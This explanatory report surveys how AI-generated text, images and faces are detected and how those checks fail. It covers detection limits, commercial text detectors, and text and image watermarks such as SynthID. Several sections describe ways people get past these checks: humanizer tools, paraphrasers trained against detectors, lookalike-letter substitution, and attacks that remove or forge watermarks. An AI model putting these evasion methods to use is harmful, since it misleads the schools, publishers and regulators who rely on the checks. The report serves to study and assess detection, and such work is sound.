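A detector can catch 90% of fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate only if the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of real and fake samples is at least 0.89, which means that the two distributions hardly overlap.

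The best possible detector often does worse than these ceilings. In the sentence example, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can flag only one in 20 long sentences, so it catches 1.5% of the generated sentences, well below the 11% ceiling. Its AUC is at most 0.565. Another generator might copy human writing perfectly, except that one sentence in ten contains a phrase no human would write. The TV is again 0.1, but a detector can catch 10.9% of the generated sentences at the same false-alarm rate. So at the same TV, a few obvious mistakes are much easier to exploit than a slight bias in everything.

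A better detector can only get closer to the ceiling on detection accuracy, which a better generator can lower. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in a simulation where scammers try to tell automated decoys from real victims. The loss from failing to improve the decoys' mimicry was larger than the gain from better detection alone. The size of that difference depends on the simulation's assumptions.

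### Many samples from one source

The limit applies to whatever the detector sees at once, and several samples contain more evidence than one. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use the example of a Twitter account with many posts, either all written by a person or all written by a machine.

Their proof works by counting. In the earlier example, a human writes about 20 long sentences out of 100, and the generator writes about 30. Each count typically varies by 4 or 5 by chance, so the two often overlap. Out of 1,000 sentences, the counts are about 200 and 300, and they typically vary by only 13 to 15. A detector that flags any source with more than 250 long sentences will then almost never be wrong.

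In general, if one sample has a TV of δ, some detector that sees n independent samples achieves

false-alarm rate + missed-attack rate ≤ 2 × exp(−nδ²/2).

With δ = 0.1, the two rates add up to at most 16% for 500 samples and 1.3% for 1,000. Below about 140 samples, the formula guarantees nothing. Halving δ quadruples the number of samples the detector needs for the same guarantee.

Extra samples can also only help up to a limit. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) uses the fact that the TV of n samples is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For ten samples with δ = 0.1, that is 0.65, so no detector could catch more than 66% of fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate. The generator with the telltale phrase reaches this limit, because one such phrase in any of the ten sentences exposes it.

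Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text, where a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so something else probably contributed to the gain, perhaps the way the researchers built the pairs.

All these calculations assume independent samples. The frames of one video share a face, a camera and a generator, so they tend to produce the same errors. If any two of the n scores have a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as the average of

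n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent scores. With r = 0.05, 1,000 frames are worth about 20 independent ones. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to dependent samples, and the number required goes up.

Extra samples can even make a false accusation more likely. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution. Suppose an honest writer happens to use long sentences 30% of the time. The detector can barely tell her from anyone else after one sentence, but it will almost certainly flag her after 1,000.

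### What the limit leaves open

Real generators may not be close to this limit. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better language models are closer to human text in TV, but acknowledge that the true distance is extremely hard to estimate. Their evidence comes from artificial three-word sequences and from four sizes of GPT-2. For GPT-2, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and compared only the order of the groups. The estimated TV fell as the models grew, but a comparison this coarse can miss most of the differences between two texts.

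Many generators aren't meant to match the distribution of genuine data. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a model built to help people write better may therefore produce text that differs from what people write on their own.

The same limit can be used to check how much room a detector has left, because TV is at least the share of fakes caught minus the false-alarm rate. In *AIGI-26*, the released version of the detector AIDE caught 0.1% of recent fakes. After retraining, it caught 88.2% with a 14% false-alarm rate, so the TV between those real and generated images was at least about 0.74. AIDE had failed at first because it had learned to look for the wrong flaws, while the fakes still had others it could detect. Some of that distance may reflect how the researchers collected the two sets of images.

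Side information can also increase the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine outputs. Schnell compares a finished essay with a conversation in which the examiner chooses each question after hearing the last answer. Questions that humans and machines answer differently increase the TV. A watermark does this by changing the generated text, and a signed record does it by giving the detector something else to examine. In *Rethinking Visual Provenance*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that any claim about such a method has to state what the verifier sees and what the attacker can change.

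### Four conditions for judging a detector

Four questions help to predict how long a detector will last:

- Does it read accidental flaws or a signal that the defender controls?
- Can an attacker test against it?
- How soon do its developers get labelled examples of new attacks?
- What false-alarm rate can its operator tolerate?

The table applies them to three face defences. These differ in several ways at once, so their histories can't show which condition matters most.

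| | Android blink check | Face ID | Passive selfie check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A natural movement | The shape of the face, from dots the phone projects | Mostly traces of copying or generation |
| Practice | Easy, on any phone with the feature | Possible, but each mask imitates one owner | Possible if an attacker can keep signing up |
| Labelled examples | Within weeks, from public demonstrations | About a week for the first known mask | Often only after a fraud comes to light |
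| Tolerable false alarms | Many, because the owner can use another unlocking method | Many, because the owner can type a passcode | A few percent |
| Result | Lasted about a month | Very few known breaks | One of 12 met the US government's limit for missed attacks in 2025 |

Control over the signal helps only if the attacker can't produce the right response. *Improvements to time bracketed authentication*, an early paper, proposed using random signals from outside to vary a scene's lighting, so that a convincing fake would have to reproduce the effect. Requests for random gestures follow the same principle, but live face swaps got past them because the attacker could perform the gesture. A secret key is harder to get around. With the method in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026), anyone can check a video's signature, but only the holder of the private key can create one. A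 failed check doesn't prove forgery, because heavy compression can also destroy the signature.

A detector can score well on benchmarks and still be defeated soon after release because attackers can practise against the product. The competitions used recorded attacks that never changed in response to a detector, whereas anyone with an Android phone could keep editing a photo until the phone accepted it. Practice helps less against Face ID because an attacker who succeeds still has to measure the next victim's face and build another mask.

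Getting labelled examples of attacks quickly helped most in the competitions, where teams that had them often got close to zero error within a year. The response to deepfakes in commercial use was much slower. Li and colleagues published their successful attacks on face-checking services in 2022, and Homeland Security added deepfakes to its tests in September 2026. Discovering an attack quickly isn't enough by itself. Google knew about the photo attack within weeks, but the repair it chose, the blink check, was easy to copy.

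The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm and how common attacks are. A phone owner who fails a face scan loses a few seconds, but a bank that rejects a genuine applicant may lose a customer. When attacks are rare, as among the bank's 100,000 sign-ups, most alarms can be false even at a 3% false-alarm rate.

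## What does the record predict for detecting AI-written text?

The face record suggests that text detectors will do well on the language models and kinds of writing in their training data, lose accuracy on new ones, and recover after retraining. The detectors of 2023 and 2024 fit this pattern. The best commercial detectors have since done better than this, catching nearly all unedited AI text from new models with very few false alarms. They are much less reliable when somebody has rewritten the text, or when a person and an AI model wrote it together.

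### How text detectors work

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, as most face detectors do. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes a classifier made by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic. The *Pangram Text Technical Report* (2024), from the American vendor Pangram Labs, adds a step called hard negative mining. The developers run the classifier on a large collection of human writing, collect the texts it wrongly flags, generate AI texts to match them, and train again on both.

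Likelihood tests need no labelled examples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and text written by AI tends to consist of words with high probabilities. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, turned this into a test with three steps:

1. Make about 100 slightly altered copies of the passage, using a second model to replace some of the words.
2. Compute the log probability of the passage and of each copy under the language model that may have written it.
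3. Compare them:

d = log p(passage) − average of log p(copies)

A passage the model wrote usually sits near a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less likely. Changes to human writing can make it more or less likely. For example, an AI passage might have a log probability of −300 and its altered copies an average of −320, so d is 20. A human passage might have −340 and its copies an average of −342, so d is 2. DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.95 on news articles from a 20-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier test of this kind. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) is a quicker version that compares individual word choices with their alternatives.

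An unusual prompt can mislead a simple likelihood test. If someone asks for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain improbable words whoever writes it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, correct for this with two closely related language models. Surprise here means the average of −log p over the text:

score = surprise of one model at the actual words / surprise of one model at the other's predictions

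The denominator estimates how surprising any continuation would be at that point. A low score indicates AI text. A GPT-4 passage about capybaras scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it. The method caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, without training on ChatGPT's output.

### The detectors of 2023 and 2024

In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier that caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

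Also in 2023, Krishna, Song and colleagues trained a model to paraphrase whole paragraphs (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*). They paraphrased each passage only once and didn't select the versions that scored best. The table shows the share of AI passages that three detectors caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | GPT-2 | GPT-2, heavily paraphrased | GPT-3.5 |
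|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% | 30.0% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 13.9% | 1.2% | 7.1% |

For DetectGPT, a newer generator did as much damage as the paraphrasing.

Krishna and colleagues proposed that companies store everything their models write and search the store for passages with the same meaning as the text being checked. With 15 million stored passages, the search caught 97% of paraphrased book passages and 80% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The method works however humanlike the text is, so the theoretical limit on detectors doesn't apply. But it requires the company's cooperation and can't recognise text from other companies' models.

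*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much broader test, covering 12 detectors, 11 language models and eight kinds of writing. The next table shows the percentage of AI-written texts that four of the detectors caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. A base model is trained only to continue text, while a chat model is also trained to answer users.

| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral, base | Mistral, chat |
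|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 | 96.3 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 47.6 | 60.5 |
| GPTZero | 38.8 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 28.9 | 95.6 |
| Originality.ai | 99.1 | 98.2 | 89.9 | 71.0 | 95.5 |
| Binoculars | 68.9 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 91.7 |

The RoBERTa classifier lost accuracy on unfamiliar text, as face anti-spoofing detectors do on unfamiliar datasets. GPTZero did far better on text from the newer GPT models than on text from GPT-2, probably because its developers had trained it on text like ChatGPT's. So a detector can fail on text from an older generator as easily as on text from a newer one.

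Some detectors also missed far more AI-written text when the subject, the model and its settings, or the characters changed. RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model, caught more than 99% of ChatGPT's book, news and Wikipedia texts but only 0.4% of its film reviews. On news, Binoculars caught every GPT-4 text at one setting, but only 0.1% of Mistral's texts when a setting discouraged repeated words. Replacing some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets cut Originality.ai's detection rate from 85% to 9% but barely affected GPTZero's.

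### Plain AI text in 2025 and 2026

Later tests of commercial detectors look very different. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and the same number from each of four language models then in wide use. The research group Epoch AI tested detector versions from June 2026 on 495 human passages and 297 from three newer models. The largest test, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), pooled 36,427 documents from 24 datasets. It also tested general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which received only a written instruction to judge each text. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs.

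| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% | 97–99%, depending on the model |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 97–99.8% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 63–97% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 100% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 99% |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 99.7% |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 97% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 97% |

Originality.ai missed AI-written texts in 2025 mostly because of where the threshold was set. Its AUC was above 0.98 for every model and kind of writing, but at a threshold of 0.5 it missed 37% of the texts from Claude Opus 4. With a separate threshold for each kind of writing, chosen using the test texts themselves, it missed less than 5%.

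Jabarian and Imas also capped each detector's false-alarm rate. At the strictest cap, 0.01%, Pangram missed about 1% of the texts from most models. The test had 1,992 human passages, so a detector could meet that cap only by flagging none of them, and its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.15%.

Larger samples support the low figure. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 English human documents that Desai and colleagues trusted most. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), it flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period in which AI text should have been rare or absent. At that rate, a university that checked 100,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about ten, compared with 1,000 at a 1% false-alarm rate.

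Most of this evidence comes from human writing that predates ChatGPT, because researchers can't be sure that later texts are human, whereas face researchers can always film another live person. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged as AI 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, and nobody knows how many of those flags were wrong. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 118 of 1,000 articles. Pangram labelled 108 of those as AI and GPTZero labelled them as human, so one of the two was making many mistakes.

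### Short texts, mathematics and non-native writers

Short texts give detectors less evidence. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's AUC ranged from 0.963 to 1 across models and kinds of writing, and GPTZero's from 0.778 to 1. Pangram's false-alarm rate rose to 2.5% on very short restaurant reviews.

Detectors also still do worse on unfamiliar subjects. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram on passages full of mathematics. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, Pangram caught 65.6% of the AI passages, compared with the more than 99% that Pangram Labs reports in other fields. The 65.6% figure is imprecise because the researchers set the threshold on 3,000 human passages, of which only three could exceed it. But the drop is large, and a likely reason is that formulas and standard proof phrases leave a writer little room for style.

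Detectors also do worse outside English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram caught 71% of the AI texts in a non-English benchmark, and an open detector caught 36%.

People who write in a second language have had the highest false-alarm rates. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and others in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Learners tend to use common words and simple constructions, which can cause a likelihood test to misclassify their writing as AI-generated.

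Pangram Labs, which sells its classifier, says in its technical report that the classifier is not biased against non-native writers. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI tested these writers as a separate group, and a low overall false-alarm rate can hide a higher rate for a minority. If 500 of a university's 10,000 honest students are non-native writers, and a detector flags 2% of them and nobody else, its overall false-alarm rate is only 0.1%.

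### Imitation and rewriting

An attacker whose mask fails has to make another one, but a program can rewrite an essay in seconds. Text also doesn't pass through a camera, printer or screen, so the rewritten essay has no physical traces of copying.

Asking a model for a different style already helps its text evade detectors. Epoch AI showed each model five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. On scientific writing, each detector missed between 24% and 29%. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss. If "mixed" counts as a detection, Pangram's overall miss rate falls to 6%.

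Companies also sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on passages rewritten by a humanizer called StealthGPT. Pangram still caught nearly all the long passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more of most kinds of passage. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), however, both detectors missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts that had been humanized.

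The choice of tool explains at least some of this variation. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed 11 commercial humanizers whose output had gone through seven commercial detectors. On average, the detectors gave text from the least successful humanizer a 13% probability of being human-written, and text from the most successful a 96% probability. Users can try several tools and keep the one that works, so the average humanizer is a poor guide to the risk.

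Rewriting can also damage the text. All 11 humanizers changed or dropped a number, name or quoted phrase in at least 35% of the documents that contained one. Many of the quoted phrases were only terms or sample wording, but the tools still altered numbers or names in 11% to 58% of the documents, depending on the tool. Such errors may deter a journalist more than a student in a hurry. Wang and colleagues found no reliable sign that the tools best at evading detectors also did the most damage.

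Some rewriting programs train directly against detectors, like the image generator that learned from detectors' scores. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, describe GradEscape, which trains a small paraphraser against a detector or a copy built from the detector's outputs. It evaded commercial detectors already in use. Ordinary paraphrasing is a less reliable way to evade detection. In RAID, it raised Originality.ai's detection rate from 85% to 97%.

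### When a person and a model both write

A face in front of a camera is either live or not, but a person may draft an essay and have an AI model polish it. Perrone and Romano used four small language models to make matched versions of 1,800 human texts and tested detectors on them at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Text | Fast-DetectGPT flagged | Binoculars flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 91.2% | 93.5% |
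| Written by AI, then rewritten by the same model | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Written by a person, then rewritten by AI | 30.8% | 15.1% |

Perrone and Romano treat the last row as a failure to detect AI, but *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) counts the same kind of text as human, so flagging it is a false alarm. In that paper's tests, Binoculars flagged 14% of paraphrased human documents at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Binoculars flagged almost the same share in both studies, which is far too low if the text counts as AI and far too high if it counts as human.

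Whether a flag is correct depends on the rule the detector is used to enforce. If a university allows students to polish their own work with AI, a flag on a polished essay is a false alarm. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that after light AI editing, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Both flagged fewer than 4% of the humanized AI abstracts. An honest author who used AI to tidy the wording was much more likely to be flagged than someone who had AI write the whole abstract and then hid it.

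A "mixed" label doesn't fully solve this. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both had very low false-alarm rates when only "AI" labels counted as false alarms, but Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" labels counted too.

Desai and colleagues left Pangram out of their comparison on polished human texts because it defines AI text differently from the datasets. The datasets count any human text run through a language model as AI text, even though the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only above a certain amount of editing. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends building and testing detectors for a specific use, because a detector that suits one policy may fail under another.

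### Retraining or a lasting style?

The strong results on plain AI text come from successive versions of Pangram. The newspaper study used version 2, Epoch AI used version 3.3.2, and Desai and colleagues used version 4.1. Detector vendors can start collecting training examples from a new language model as soon as it comes out, as they can with public image generators.

*LLMTrace* (2025) also points to training data. Its detectors did slightly better on newer language models than on older ones. The researchers attribute this to the newer models resembling those in the training data, while the oldest were small open models that the data barely covered. They warn against concluding that newer models are easier to detect.

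But general-purpose models have become good detectors without being retrained for the task. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models released between 2024 and 2026 the same instruction and no examples. Accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026. The progress that improves text generators therefore also improves detectors. General image networks helped with face anti-spoofing too, but they needed further training on attacks.

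These models may have seen some of the test texts, or discussions of AI writing, during training. But memory of the test texts can't explain the whole result. On 200 stories that people published or AI models generated after the detectors' training ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

The models also seem to recognise particular styles. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no model exceeded 35% for the eight other developers. Much of this style probably comes from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. In RAID, GPTZero caught 96% of the texts from Mistral's chat model but 29% of those from its base model. Changes in training can therefore change the style, and *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) studies how to reduce it.

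Style has been a more durable clue to AI writing than predictable wording. Wang and colleagues had two models from 2026 rewrite US government texts in a deliberately AI-like style. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which look for predictable wording, had AUCs of 0.37 and 0.39, so they tended to rate the human originals as more likely to be AI-written than the rewrites. Jev, a general model that chooses between stated options, had an AUC of 0.943 on a larger set that also included rewrites by older models. However, at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

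The new models may not be the main cause of the two low AUCs, since both methods already performed poorly on human text rewritten by older models. In *WaveDetect* (2026), Binoculars' AUC differed by only about 0.03 across successive versions of GPT-4o. As with deepfakes, small updates to a generator may affect detection much less than a new way of producing the text.

Running an old commercial detector on text from much newer models would be a direct test. If version 2 of Pangram still caught nearly all the plain text that models wrote in late 2026, a lasting style would mainly explain why detectors have kept up. If version 2 missed much of that text but version 4.1 caught it, the main explanation would be retraining.

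## What does the record predict for watermarks?

The face record suggests that watermarks will keep identifying unedited output from the companies that add them, even as AI models improve. They will probably do little to stop people who rewrite the output or use a model without a watermark.

### A signal the defender adds

Most of the detectors covered so far look for accidental flaws in fakes. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that the generator's operator adds on purpose, using a secret key. It is closer to flashing random colours at a face, or signing a video inside the camera, than to texture analysis. If a language model wrote exactly as people do, a detector that relies on style would fail, but the model's operator could still mark the text.

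Watermarks can meet three of the four conditions for a lasting detector: the defender controls the signal, nobody has to collect examples of new fakes, and the false-alarm rate can be very low. Whether they meet the fourth, that attackers can't practise against the detector, depends on who has access to it.

### A watermark made of word choices

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hide a signal in these draws:

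1. Combine the secret key with the previous token to start a random number generator.
2. Use the random numbers to split the vocabulary into a favoured part and the rest. A different previous token gives a different split.
3. Add a small bonus δ to the score of every favoured token, then draw the next token as usual.

If the favoured tokens together had a probability of p, the bonus raises it to

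p′ = p × e^δ / (p × e^δ + 1 − p).

With δ = 2, a 50% chance of picking a favoured token rises to 88%. If the model is 99% certain of a non-favoured token, the chance of picking a favoured one rises only from 1% to 7%, so the watermark seldom replaces a word the text needs.

Detection requires the key but not the model. The detector recreates each split and counts the favoured tokens. For a text of T tokens, of which g are favoured, when the favoured part is a share γ of the vocabulary,

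z = (g − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ)).

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of favoured tokens exceeds the chance level. With 200 tokens and half the vocabulary favoured, a writer who doesn't know the key will use about 100 favoured tokens, give or take 7. A text with 130 has a z-score of 30 / √50, or about 4.2, which happens by chance a little more than once in 100,000 texts.

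| Text | Tokens | Favoured tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human text | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Watermarked text | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| The same text after rewriting | 200 | 110 | 1.4 |
| A longer rewritten text | 1,600 | 880 | 4.0 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4. Rewriting that lowers the count of favoured tokens to 110 therefore hides the watermark, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag 8% or 9% of human texts. The text in the last row has the same share of favoured tokens, 55%, but is eight times as long, which brings z back up to the threshold. A watermark can thus survive rewriting in a long document that would hide it in a short one.

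In tests with δ = 2, watermarked passages of about 200 tokens contained 160 favoured tokens on average. The detector caught 98.4% of these passages and flagged none of about 500 human texts. Most of the passages it missed were ones where the model had little choice of next token, such as memorised text.

The main advantage of watermarks over other text detectors is that their false-alarm rate, about 3 in 100,000 at z = 4, can be calculated. The rate follows from the random splits, so in principle it should be no higher for people writing in a second language. Repetition can make the calculation inaccurate, because a favoured pair of words such as "Barack Obama" counts again each time it appears. A proposed fix is to count each pair only once.

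### SynthID for text and images

Google DeepMind's SynthID has versions for several kinds of media. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the text version, which chooses each token through a knockout tournament. With three rounds, it works like this:

1. Draw eight candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities. The same token can appear more than once.
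2. Use the key and the last four tokens to give every token three random marks, each 0 or 1.
3. Pair the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first mark goes through, and a random choice settles ties.
4. Repeat with the second and third marks until one token is left.

The detector averages the marks over the whole text. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and watermarked text scores higher. In a first-round match between two different tokens, the winner has a mark of 1 three times out of four. If both candidates are the same token, the chance is only one in two. So if c is the chance that the two are the same,

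average first mark = 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − c).

With ten equally likely tokens, c is 0.1 and the average is 0.725. If one token is 99% certain, the average is only 0.505.

When each match has two competitors, the tournament leaves every token's probability unchanged on average over the random marks. Google compared nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark, and the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by a statistically insignificant 0.01%. On open models, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the watermark was easier to detect than the best earlier method that also preserves text quality. It also worked consistently across languages, whereas detectors such as Pangram do worse outside English.

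Progress in generators can still weaken a text watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves less room for the signal. A detector may then need longer texts to reach the same confidence.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image version. One neural network slightly changes a finished picture, and another detects those changes. Because the mark is added after the picture is made, the method works with any image generator. Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. The published evaluation covers a variant for business partners, with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1%. After everyday alterations such as compression, this variant missed fewer marks on average than the other methods tested, and people noticed fewer flaws.

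These tests measure accidental damage, not determined attacks. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible, so they try to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. The image detector is also a trained network, so attackers who can query it may be able to practise against it, as they do against face detectors. Google had, however, opened its checking service only to trusted testers.

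### Can an attacker always remove a watermark?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark "strong" if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without seriously lowering the quality of the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether an answer is as good as the original, and must have a way to make small random changes that often preserve quality and that lead, fairly quickly, to any other good answer.

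Suppose someone starts with a watermarked essay, keeps making such changes and rejects any that lower its quality. After enough changes, the essay is in effect a random draw from all good essays on the question. Only a small share of those can carry the watermark, because otherwise the detector would flag many human essays. The final essay is therefore very probably unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the key and can change the essay's meaning, as long as the essay would get the same grade.

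Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on three text watermarks. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for Kirchenbauer's scheme and from 8.2 to 1.5 for a second scheme. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones, but this comparison covered only the successful attacks. Zhang's team expects attacks to become more effective as models improve, partly because better models will judge quality better.

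*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions on three text watermarks, including Kirchenbauer's. Even after 100 to 1,000 rounds of changes, language models always identified which of two starting texts an edited text came from, so the changes had not produced anything like a random draw. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgements. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but the success rate fell to about 10% after people checked whether the text was still as good.

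The tracing result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a text can lose its watermark and still resemble the original, for example after paraphrasing. The removal rates are more informative, but they come from models available by early 2025. Better editing models and judges would probably raise the rates.

Some watermarks have mathematical guarantees. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that, given a suitable error-correcting code and a text with enough unpredictability, a watermark can survive when almost half the tokens are randomly replaced. This is compatible with the impossibility result, because Zhang and colleagues' attacker chooses the changes and can make as many as necessary. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) derives a separate limit without assuming that the attacker can judge quality. In practice, the effort and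 loss of quality involved in removing a watermark matter more than whether removal is possible. A student may accept a slightly worse essay, while a company producing thousands of articles may not want to check each one.

### Removal and forgery of image watermarks

Image watermarks did much worse in a public contest. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that attracted 298 teams. Its two tracks gave attackers different amounts of information about the watermarks. In both, the top five teams removed the marks from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping visual quality high.

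Unlike in the early face contests, the attackers here got feedback and adapted as they went, while the defences stayed the same. The 89% therefore describes skilled attackers with those advantages. Someone without access to the detector would not know which attempts had worked.

An attacker can also forge a watermark, for instance to make people dismiss a genuine photo as AI-generated. The review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) cites an audit of watermarks for autoregressive image generators, which build a picture piece by piece. In that audit, a single marked image could be enough for an attacker to remove or imitate the mark without access to the key or the model.

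Text watermarks face a trade-off between resisting removal and resisting forgery. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' basic scheme, a vocabulary split that depends on one previous token survives editing better than one that depends on five. But an outsider can also infer its hidden preferences more easily from a large amount of marked text. A digital signature is harder to forge, but it usually sits in the file's metadata, which a screenshot or format conversion can remove.

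### Models without a watermark

A watermark can identify only the output of operators who add one. The text version of SynthID changes only how the software draws each token, so anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can leave that change out. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is hard to enforce on such models.

Suppose a university receives 500 human essays and 500 AI essays, including 400 from models that watermark their text. If its detectors catch 90% of the watermarked essays, they flag 360. Of the 640 essays that pass, 140, or 22%, are by AI. If the students then learn about the watermarks and all switch to models without them, every AI essay passes, even though the detectors would still catch 90% of watermarked essays.

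Each company also has its own key, so checking a text thoroughly means running many detectors. With 50 independent detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, 39% of human texts would set off at least one. At Kirchenbauer and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000, 0.15% would do so.

Watermark coverage can be incomplete even within one company. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks, but for six of the older ones, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings for how the model picks words.

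A detected watermark is also weak evidence of authorship. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which describes the method as a version of SynthID's, explains that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. A university that bans AI writing but allows AI translation could therefore flag a student who followed its rules. A human essay that Claude has only proofread may contain too few of Claude's words for a detector to notice.

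### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to add machine-readable marks to the output. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, explains that a later regulation gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December. That deadline has passed, so the duty now applies to older systems too.

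The European Commission announced the final code in June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding. The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). According to Anthropic, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July.

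The Act treats hidden marks and visible labels separately. Deepfakes, and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, need a clear label. People can't read a hidden mark without a detector, and Ball argues that most people can't get access to one. Anthropic, for example, offers its text detector only to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media and universities, and to some businesses.

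Outsiders also struggle to check whether a company is complying. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. The test asked the model to repeat a string of digits and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark should make the preferred fruit depend on the digits. The test detected SynthID's text watermark on a local model, but it found no watermark in ten set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

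One possible reason is that SynthID leaves a word unmarked if the few words before it have already appeared. The published code checks for such repeats only in the model's answer. When Desyatirikov made his local version check the prompt too, the watermark stayed active elsewhere but disappeared at the point the test measured. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

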